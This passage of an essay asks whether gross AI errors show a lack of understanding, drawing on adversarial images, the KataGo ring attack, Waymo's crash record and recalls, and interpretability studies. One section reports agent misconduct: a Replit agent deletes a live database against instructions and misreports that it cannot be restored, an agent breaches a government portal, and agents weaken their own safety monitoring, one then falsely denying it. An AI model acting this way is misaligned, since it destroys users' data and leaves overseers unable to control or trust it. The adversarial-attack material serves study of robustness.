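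The networks' average had to be 50%, because anyone who agreed with one network in a pair contradicted the other. The useful result is that none of the four agreed with people noticeably more often than the rest. A fairer comparison used 17 other networks that the search had not targeted. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither the larger networks nor those that best resisted attacks did clearly better. All of these networks are specialised image classifiers, so chatbots that can process images may behave differently.

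### The ring that KataGo doesn't see

Go is a more striking case, because the best programs play far better than any human. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when researchers attacked it, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations. This search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

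Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The first one learned to trick KataGo, when it played without search, into ending the game too early. The researchers gave KataGo a simple rule against this, and the attacker then lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo, and this one found a different weakness.

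The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has plenty of chances to save the ring but doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

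Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

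KataGo's training games probably included too few rings. *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on LessWrong, puts their frequency at much less than a few tenths of a percent, too low for the network to learn a general method. This fits the idea that networks learn rarely useful skills last, and it suggests that training KataGo on more rings would help.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers tried this in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Its judgement of such positions improved sharply within two months. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits.

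Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence had, and it raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back up to 92%. They also tested two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type.

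| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions, as of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used rings, but the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. People find the differences subtle, and all the versions are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to beat nearly every attacker it had trained against and then lost to the next one. This is the best evidence so far that a kind of error can persist after every known example has been fixed. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of its games against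 a version with 512 visits.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough set of attacks might work. They also mention a network combining both designs that coped better with rings but still misjudged some. They tested no version of KataGo later than May 2024, so later versions may well do better. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the type of network is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself, an opponent with the same habits, may never explore positions that both sides misjudge.

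Searching for longer before each move is the closest thing in Go to letting a reasoning model work for longer. Against the original attacker, longer search reduced KataGo's losses only slowly, from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. After the nine rounds of training, by contrast, going from 512 to 4,096 visits cut its losses to the separately trained attacker from 81% to 4%. Extra search evidently helps much more when a program has partly learned to counter the attack. But it was not a complete defence, because the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

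Language models face a similar problem when someone hides instructions in a document they read. *Position* argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks that alter pictures.

### Would people survive such a search?

A sceptic would say that KataGo never learned what makes a group of stones safe. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a discussion of how Go networks work, describes the ring trick as making the network misjudge how many empty points remain next to the ring. A person who can count those points along a line can also count them around a ring. KataGo seems to have learned a method that works in nearly all the positions that come up in self-play, much as the skin-lesion network learned to look for rulers.

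One can reply that every learned system has blind spots, including the human brain. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equally long lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal, but we don't conclude that those people lack the concept of length. So a persistent, predictable error doesn't necessarily show that a concept is missing.

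But people can work around an illusion. Anyone who has measured the two lines will say they are equal, however they look. Search should give KataGo a similar check on its initial evaluation, but the program usually lost to the attack even with ten million visits per move. Illusions also tend to be mild, such as a line looking somewhat too long, whereas an attacked network may label an elephant a clock.

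This comparison may still be unfair, because nobody can search a person's brain for weaknesses as thoroughly as they can search a network. Attackers can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, or play thousands of games against a copy of it that never learns from its defeats. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have similar weaknesses that nobody has been able to search for.

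There is some evidence that they do. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle image changes designed to fool networks also sway people's judgements. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a stronger effect: small changes to a picture made people see a quite different kind of object. The researchers could find such changes with adversarially trained networks, but not with ordinary ones. Ordinary networks resemble people much less. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people's agreement with networks on adversarial pictures fell to near chance once the researchers ruled out educated guesses from features such as colour.

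Some of the altered pictures that fool people may really have come to look like something else. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attack that altered a picture of a house until both the network and nearly all the human observers took it for a road. If the altered picture does look more like a road, the network is classifying it much as people do, and the test is wrong to count that as a failure.

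People probably have blind spots that a thorough enough search would find, so a failure that turns up only in a search is weak evidence that a system understands nothing. The rings are better evidence of a missing concept, because KataGo still lost to new ones after nine rounds of training on rings. Tseng and colleagues observe that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the trick, and the same explanation covers rings of every shape.

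## What systems in use show

Ordinary use is a better guide to how often gross errors happen than a deliberate search for them, because most users aren't trying to make the system fail. But calculating an error rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures, and companies seldom publish the number of uses. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, does publish its mileage. Its cars differ from chatbots, but they also rely on neural networks that learn from data, and driverless cars have a longer public record than any other AI system that acts without a person at the controls.

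### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower.

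| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The human figures are partly an estimate, because Waymo takes them from police reports and raises them to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar difference over an earlier period. It put injury crashes 81% below the human rate across about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

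Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a better standard for judging gross errors. Waymo has used such a driver as a model in other research, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

Waymo's figures to December 2025, about 100 million miles earlier, already showed an 82% reduction in injury crashes. These totals are cumulative, so they change slowly, but the reduction would have risen to about 85% if the cars had halved their injury rate over the latest 100 million miles. The figure for serious injuries did improve, from 92% to 95%, but it is based on only about three crashes. Waymo's cars seem to have kept a low crash rate in the first half of 2026 without improving much.

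### School buses, floods and closed lanes

A driverless car can make a bad mistake without hitting anything, and crash rates don't include those mistakes. Waymo has reported several to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, in recalls, which for driverless cars are usually software updates.

One Waymo recall concerned school buses. In Texas and elsewhere, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, attributes this to an August 2025 change in how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included a feature that kept the cars from getting in the way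 of buses. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car out of the way.

The older software had the same feature and didn't make this mistake, which is the kind of backsliding Ernest Davis worried about in language models. A sceptic could add that nobody who knew why the bus had stopped would drive past it as a courtesy. An engineer would more likely see two priorities in the wrong order, and Waymo responded by reversing them.

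Waymo finished updating the 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025. A week later, NHTSA cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district in an email to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

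In November 2026, NHTSA announced that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software update, and it opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It has not yet reached a finding. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

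At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a morning in Austin in January when a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

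Floods caused another recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood carried it into a creek. A month later, after Waymo had taken measures to prevent this, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. An Atlanta passenger told AJC (2026) that her car got stuck three times on one trip, the first time after it pulled into a flooded church car park for safety.

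The freeway errors look the least like human mistakes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones in Phoenix. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. An alert driver would hardly ever make these mistakes, though people do sometimes drive into floodwater or past school buses.

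Seven cars made this mistake on the same day. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read them correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that confuses one may confuse every car that meets it. A fleet can therefore have a low error rate over a year and still make the same dangerous mistake many times in one evening.

Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June and went back to using freeways. In November it issued another recall, of 4,488 cars, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). California had barred the company from its freeways days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate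 occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", though nobody reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports a second recall that day, for cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to by hand. Waymo is thus the clearest real example of a system that beats people on average but still makes errors that few people would make. The 82% figure doesn't reflect any of the freeway errors, because Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, and most of those errors injured nobody.

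### Maps, rules and remote staff

Waymo fixed some of these faults by improving the software and others by keeping the cars away from the problem. For floods, it first changed its maps and used weather information to keep cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. The software's response to water stayed the same while Waymo worked on a final remedy.

That helps explain the failure in Atlanta. Waymo was relying on flash flood alerts from the National Weather Service, and the car reached the water before the agency had issued one, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A driver with no weather forecast can still see a flooded road and stop. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as it already had in San Antonio. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith called this the right short-term decision, but said a taxi service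 has to be able to work in bad weather eventually.

Waymo's June changes for freeways combined both kinds of remedy. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them priority over other hazards. Waymo also improved its handling of closures that road authorities had planned in advance, and let remote staff do more once a car had entered a construction zone. The cars still had trouble with closed lanes in the autumn. At the end of November Waymo had no final fix, so it kept its cars off freeways altogether.

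Waymo told AJC that its remote staff can suggest manoeuvres and give a car information about its surroundings, but that the software always does the driving. This works well if few cars need help at once. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed.

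All this makes it hard to judge what the low crash rate means for the dispute about understanding. People who see reliability as an engineering problem can fairly count the rate as a success, because passengers care about arriving safely, whatever combination of networks, maps and people gets them there. But the low rate is a result of the whole service, including decisions about where and when to drive, so the learned model shouldn't get all the credit. For example, keeping the cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes without improving how the software handles cones.

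### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents depends on how much people use a system as well as how often it fails. If errors per use fall tenfold while use grows twentyfold, incidents double, and newspapers will have twice as many failures to report even though the system has become more reliable.

NHTSA says most school bus incidents came after the update, but Waymo's cars also drove roughly eight times as many miles during school weeks after the update as they had with the faulty software. That software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, when the cars were driving about two million miles a week by NHTSA's estimate. Within months they were driving more than four million a week, and the period after the update includes about 40 weeks of school.

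If 60% of the incidents came after the update, the rate per mile fell by about four-fifths and the update worked fairly well. If 90% did, the rate rose slightly and the update achieved nothing. Both shares are majorities, and NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Crash counts also depend on who has to report. Driverless car companies had to report even very minor incidents to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes on public roads that several companies had reported, and judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing the raw count with police records would therefore have made the driverless cars look more than four times as bad as they were.

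An error usually becomes an incident only if nobody catches it first, and people check a system less once it has worked well for months. They also give it more important work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says many drivers already trust partly automated cars too much, even though the driver must be ready to take over at any moment.

Some of these effects raise the count and others lower it. A company that fears bad publicity may keep an incident quiet, and many errors have no victim who would notice them. So a rising count alone doesn't show whether a system is getting worse, staying the same or improving rapidly.

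### Agents that blunder and agents that overstep

The evidence on gross errors by software agents is mostly just counts. The best-known case is from July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that the database could not be restored. Lemkin recovered the data himself.

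Deleting a customer's live database during a freeze on changes was a gross error because hardly any competent programmer would do it. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own action is also generated text and may have little to do with the cause. Replit responded by separating the databases agents use for development from the live ones. Like Waymo's flood maps, this protects customers whether or not the next model has better judgement.

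The cases that attracted most attention in 2026 were of a different kind. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, from June, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The agent went beyond what anyone had authorised, but breaking into a protected system takes skill, so the breach isn't evidence that it can't work out how things fit together. If anything, such cases suggest ability without enough restraint.

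The claim about gross errors concerns blunders, where a system does something foolish because it has misjudged the situation. An agent that knowingly crosses a limit is a serious safety problem, but it bears on the claim only indirectly. It is often hard to tell the two apart. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. They may have misread the instructions in a way no sensible employee would, but one of them then falsely denied weakening the monitoring, which looks more like concealment than confusion. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

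Readers may disagree about whether the Replit case was a blunder or disobedience, because the agent broke an explicit instruction but gained nothing by it.

OpenAI's list doesn't include the number of tasks its agents performed, so readers can't work out how often such cases occur. Most of the cases also date from May and June, which makes them weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September and did far better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests of safe computer use.

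### Invented cases and wrong news

Lawyers have repeatedly submitted AI fabrications to courts. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with such fabrications. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and several hundred by the end of that year.

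The growth in cases shows that models still fabricate citations, but not that they do so more often. Far more lawyers, and people representing themselves, were using chatbots by then, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented citations. Each case also required someone to file a document without checking it. Looking up whether a decision exists takes a minute or two, so the database records misplaced trust as much as fabrication.

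Tests of chatbots on news questions are more useful because the testers know how many questions they asked. In 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, judged about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Many of the other problems were missing or misleading sources, which are hardly gross errors. One gross error was an answer that named Francis as the current pope months after his death.

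The BBC had run a similar test on its own journalism less than a year earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found the opposite trend. It asked ten chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, they repeated it 35% of the time and never declined. The share of responses that corrected the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots had become both more helpful and more misleading, much as Zhou and colleagues had found with earlier models. Some of NewsGuard's questions imitated people trying to spread the claim, so the test was partly adversarial.

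The two results are compatible, because the BBC asked ordinary questions about the news and NewsGuard asked about falsehoods. But a reader who saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of how chatbots were changing. Both results are more than a year old, and the models have changed a great deal since.

### How long an error has to stay away

A single incident proves that a kind of error still occurs, but proving that it has stopped takes much longer. To be 95% confident that a fault happens less than once in 10 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 30 million miles without it, which would take seven to eight weeks at four million miles a week.

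That assumes every mile is a fair test, and most are not. A car can't pass a school bus illegally in the summer holidays or drive into a flood in dry weather, so the months after a repair may pass without a failure only because the situation hasn't come up. Cars that stay off freeways provide no evidence about closed freeway lanes. Each new software release also makes earlier miles weaker evidence, since the school bus fault arrived in an update to cars that had previously behaved well.

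Even a detailed incident report may leave the cause of an error unclear. In its freeway recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the May errors to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the software would have identified the danger but made a bad trade-off. Only the second, a failure to recognise what the cones meant, looks much like the missing understanding that the sceptics describe.

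## Is missing understanding the cause?

As with Waymo's software, it is unclear what caused most gross errors. The sceptics' argument holds only if the system failed because it did not understand. Testing that requires some idea of what understanding is, and researchers are split. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that asked 480 people working on language technology whether a model trained only on text could ever "understand natural language in some nontrivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

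### What would count as understanding

On one account, understanding something means behaving correctly across very different cases. A participant at a workshop that Mitchell described in 2020 proposed a test using the word "jump". The machine should jump when told to, point out someone else who is jumping, and act out a jump with two fingers. It should also jump without hitting the ceiling, and gently if people are near. Only behaviour counts as evidence in this test, but a trick that passes one part is unlikely to pass them all.

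The variety is essential. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a language model called BERT that did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should still be allowed to vote, and the two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they rewrote the items to remove those clues, BERT did no better than guessing. A much larger model could exploit clues too complicated for any person to notice, so even a good behavioural test may be easier than it looks.

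On another account, understanding requires a compact internal model of how something works. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, which concisely explained the cause of the planets' motion. Understanding of this sort needs little data and few assumptions. An enormous store of correlations could also produce correct answers, so someone who holds this view will want to look inside the network or see how it extrapolates from a few examples. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses cases from the philosophy of science to question whether even having a world model amounts to human-level understanding.

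Others think that understanding requires a connection to the world. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that a model learns that "Paris" tends to occur near "France" and "capital", which is a fact about what people write, and never checks a sentence against the city itself. No score on a written test could answer this objection. But there may be several kinds of connection, and a system might have one without the others. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses kinds that include connection through the senses, through reference to things, and through the relations among words.

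A missing connection to the world is a poor explanation of particular errors, whatever its merits as a theory of meaning. A model trained only on text lacks that connection whether its answer is right or wrong. The missing connection may leave gaps in what the model knows, as LeCun argues, but then the gaps explain the errors. The idea of an internal model is more useful here, because a system can have a good internal model of some things and a bad one, or none, of others.

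### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for such models comes from experiments with the board game Othello, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes in detail. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips every line of enemy discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. A single move can change many squares, so a list of moves does not show directly who holds which square. In 2023 a team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. It learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening that the team had kept out of the training data. That opening leads to a quarter of all possible games.

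To find out how, the researchers trained probes, which are small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Their best probes identified the state of a square (black, white or empty) with an error rate of 1.7%. But simple probes failed, which left room to doubt that the network itself represented the board in any usable form. Another team then used a simple probe to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and it read nearly every square correctly. For each state, this probe computes a score **w**·**x** + *b* from the internal numbers **x**, fixed weights **w** and a constant *b*, then picks the state with the highest score.

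A network may contain a fact without using it, so both teams also edited the network's internal numbers, for example to change a black disc to white in its representation of the board. Othello-GPT then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict the next item can build a working model of what its data describe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

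But the network's model of the board isn't compact. A person needs only one rule about trapped discs for the whole board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, later work found that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules. One of them updates certain squares only when a player has just moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how late in the game it is and favour moves that are common at that stage.

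The network's representation of the board also carries over poorly to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further on small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, did so 70% of the time, no more often than one that had not been trained on Othello (71%). It was also worse than the untrained network at distinguishing different boards. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and its original training had rewarded only legal next moves.

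The choice of training games also matters. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compares the two original versions of Othello-GPT by forcing them into moves they would not have chosen. The version trained on random games carried on almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Yet Beckmann and Queloz had seen a mark of understanding in this more fragile version, because squares across the whole board influenced its moves, much as they influence an expert's.

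*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) suggests a way to describe such mixed results. Two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes will agree on every question about that map. But if both are then given reports about a different area, one might draw a new map while the other keeps using the old one. Testing them on the old map would not have revealed this difference. The Othello experiments show that a network can use a board, but not that it could work out a new game, and many of the cases that interest the sceptics are more like a new game.

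### Plans, sums and a divided committee

Othello-GPT is a toy model, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of a commercial one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had worked the answer out in two steps, although a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time.

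They also asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the model a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and changing them changed the line's ending. A system that produces one word at a time can evidently plan several words ahead. The researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These results show that such processes occur, but not how often.

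Marcus thought the absence of a rule was most obvious in arithmetic, but Beckmann and Queloz describe a tiny network that did find one. Researchers trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on sums it had never seen jumped to nearly 100%. It had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add angles with the school formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. Because angles repeat after a full circle, this gives the remainder automatically. The network learned the rule only when training also penalised large weights, which favours short solutions over long lists. There are only 12,769 such sums, so the network never had to handle longer numbers, but it shows that neural networks can learn a rule.

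A commercial model is messier. To add 36 and 59, one part of Claude 3.5 estimates the sum at roughly 92 while another computes the last digit, 5, and the two results combine to give 95. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a gigantic committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Some members have a general rule and others have a memorised phrase or a crude association, and the output depends on their combined weight.

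This explains some gross errors more precisely than "it does not understand" does. In one case that Beckmann and Queloz cite, researchers located a mechanism in a model that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, for instance that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, because mechanisms that respond to content overrode the correct one. People also tend to reject valid arguments whose conclusions they find unbelievable, though they can learn to set the content aside.

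### Good definitions and bad examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* is the sceptics' most direct evidence. Its title refers to sham villages that were only façades. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then fills a gap in such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and afterwards correctly judges that the word doesn't rhyme.

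Mancoridis, Vafa and their co-authors tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model got a definition right, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The models misjudged whether something was an example of the concept in about 27% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and also 40% of the time when asked to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

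This may not be so different from a student who can recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they give examples, but they did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. Some of the literary failures could also come from the way models receive text, in chunks that don't spell out sounds or syllables, though that can't explain the failures in game theory. When the researchers credited a model with a concept only if it gave the definition and also answered several practical questions correctly, its later answers improved only modestly.

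A further test is harder to explain away. The researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks. So at least two different faults are involved, since GPT-4o was often inconsistent about what a concept covered, while DeepSeek-R1 was consistent but often failed to apply the concept when editing.

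All of these models date from early 2025 or before. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026) finds a similar gap in a different field. It compares how well models recognise what a person believes with how well they use that belief to predict what the person will do. Showing a model worked examples closed much of the gap without changing its weights, even when the examples came from other kinds of situation, which suggests that models often have the ability but don't use it. With the examples, some models got better at predicting behaviour but worse at judging it. The models tested were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), so the leading models of 2026 may behave differently.

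*TempoBench* (2025) tested larger models separately on following a system's steps and on identifying what caused a result. Leading models got between 75% and 96% of the steps right. When asked for causes, models that did not reason at length found about 94% of the true ones, but only about 48% of the causes they listed were correct. Models that reasoned at length were more accurate, with about 65% of their listed causes correct, but they missed nearly half of the true ones.

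### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether good prediction leads to a good theory. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect), even for solar systems it had not seen.

Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces, then had a program search for the formula that best matched its output. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁, which doesn't involve distance. The search method does work, since it recovered Newton's law from another model that was given the true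 masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words. A network given data in this form has to learn which bins are next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501. The orbit network had learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to find a law that depends on distance. In a simpler experiment, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of space.

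Liu and colleagues then gave networks plain coordinates, adding some noise during training so that small errors would not compound. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. Newton's forces appeared clearly only when the researchers limited a network to the last two positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times Δ*t*². With only two positions, a network has to compute the acceleration, and therefore the force. Given a hundred positions, it can continue the curve instead, which gave better predictions.

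The reply shows that a change of design can produce the deeper model, but Liu and colleagues knew Newton's law and chose two positions because of it. They also showed only that the forces could be read from inside the network, not that the network would use them on a new task, which is what Vafa tested. Both studies are evidence against the idea that accurate prediction guarantees understanding, since the networks that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that had learned the forces. Neither is much direct evidence about chatbots, whose training data includes textbooks that state Newton's law.

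### Other causes, and how to separate them

The bins in the orbit study are a cause of error that has little to do with understanding. Language models have a similar problem with spelling because they receive a word as one or more tokens, not as the letters a person would count. Several other ordinary causes can make a capable system look foolish, and there is a change that should remove the error in each case.

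| Possible cause | Change that should remove the error |
|---|---|
| Tokens hide letters or digits | Put spaces between the letters or digits |
| The model misreads a picture | Replace the picture with an accurate description |
| Missing context | Supply the missing facts, or let the model keep its notes |
| Training rewarded guessing | State that a wrong answer costs more than "I don't know" |
| Too little effort on a question that looks easy | Make the model reason for longer |
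| The test is faulty | Have an expert check the question and the official answer |

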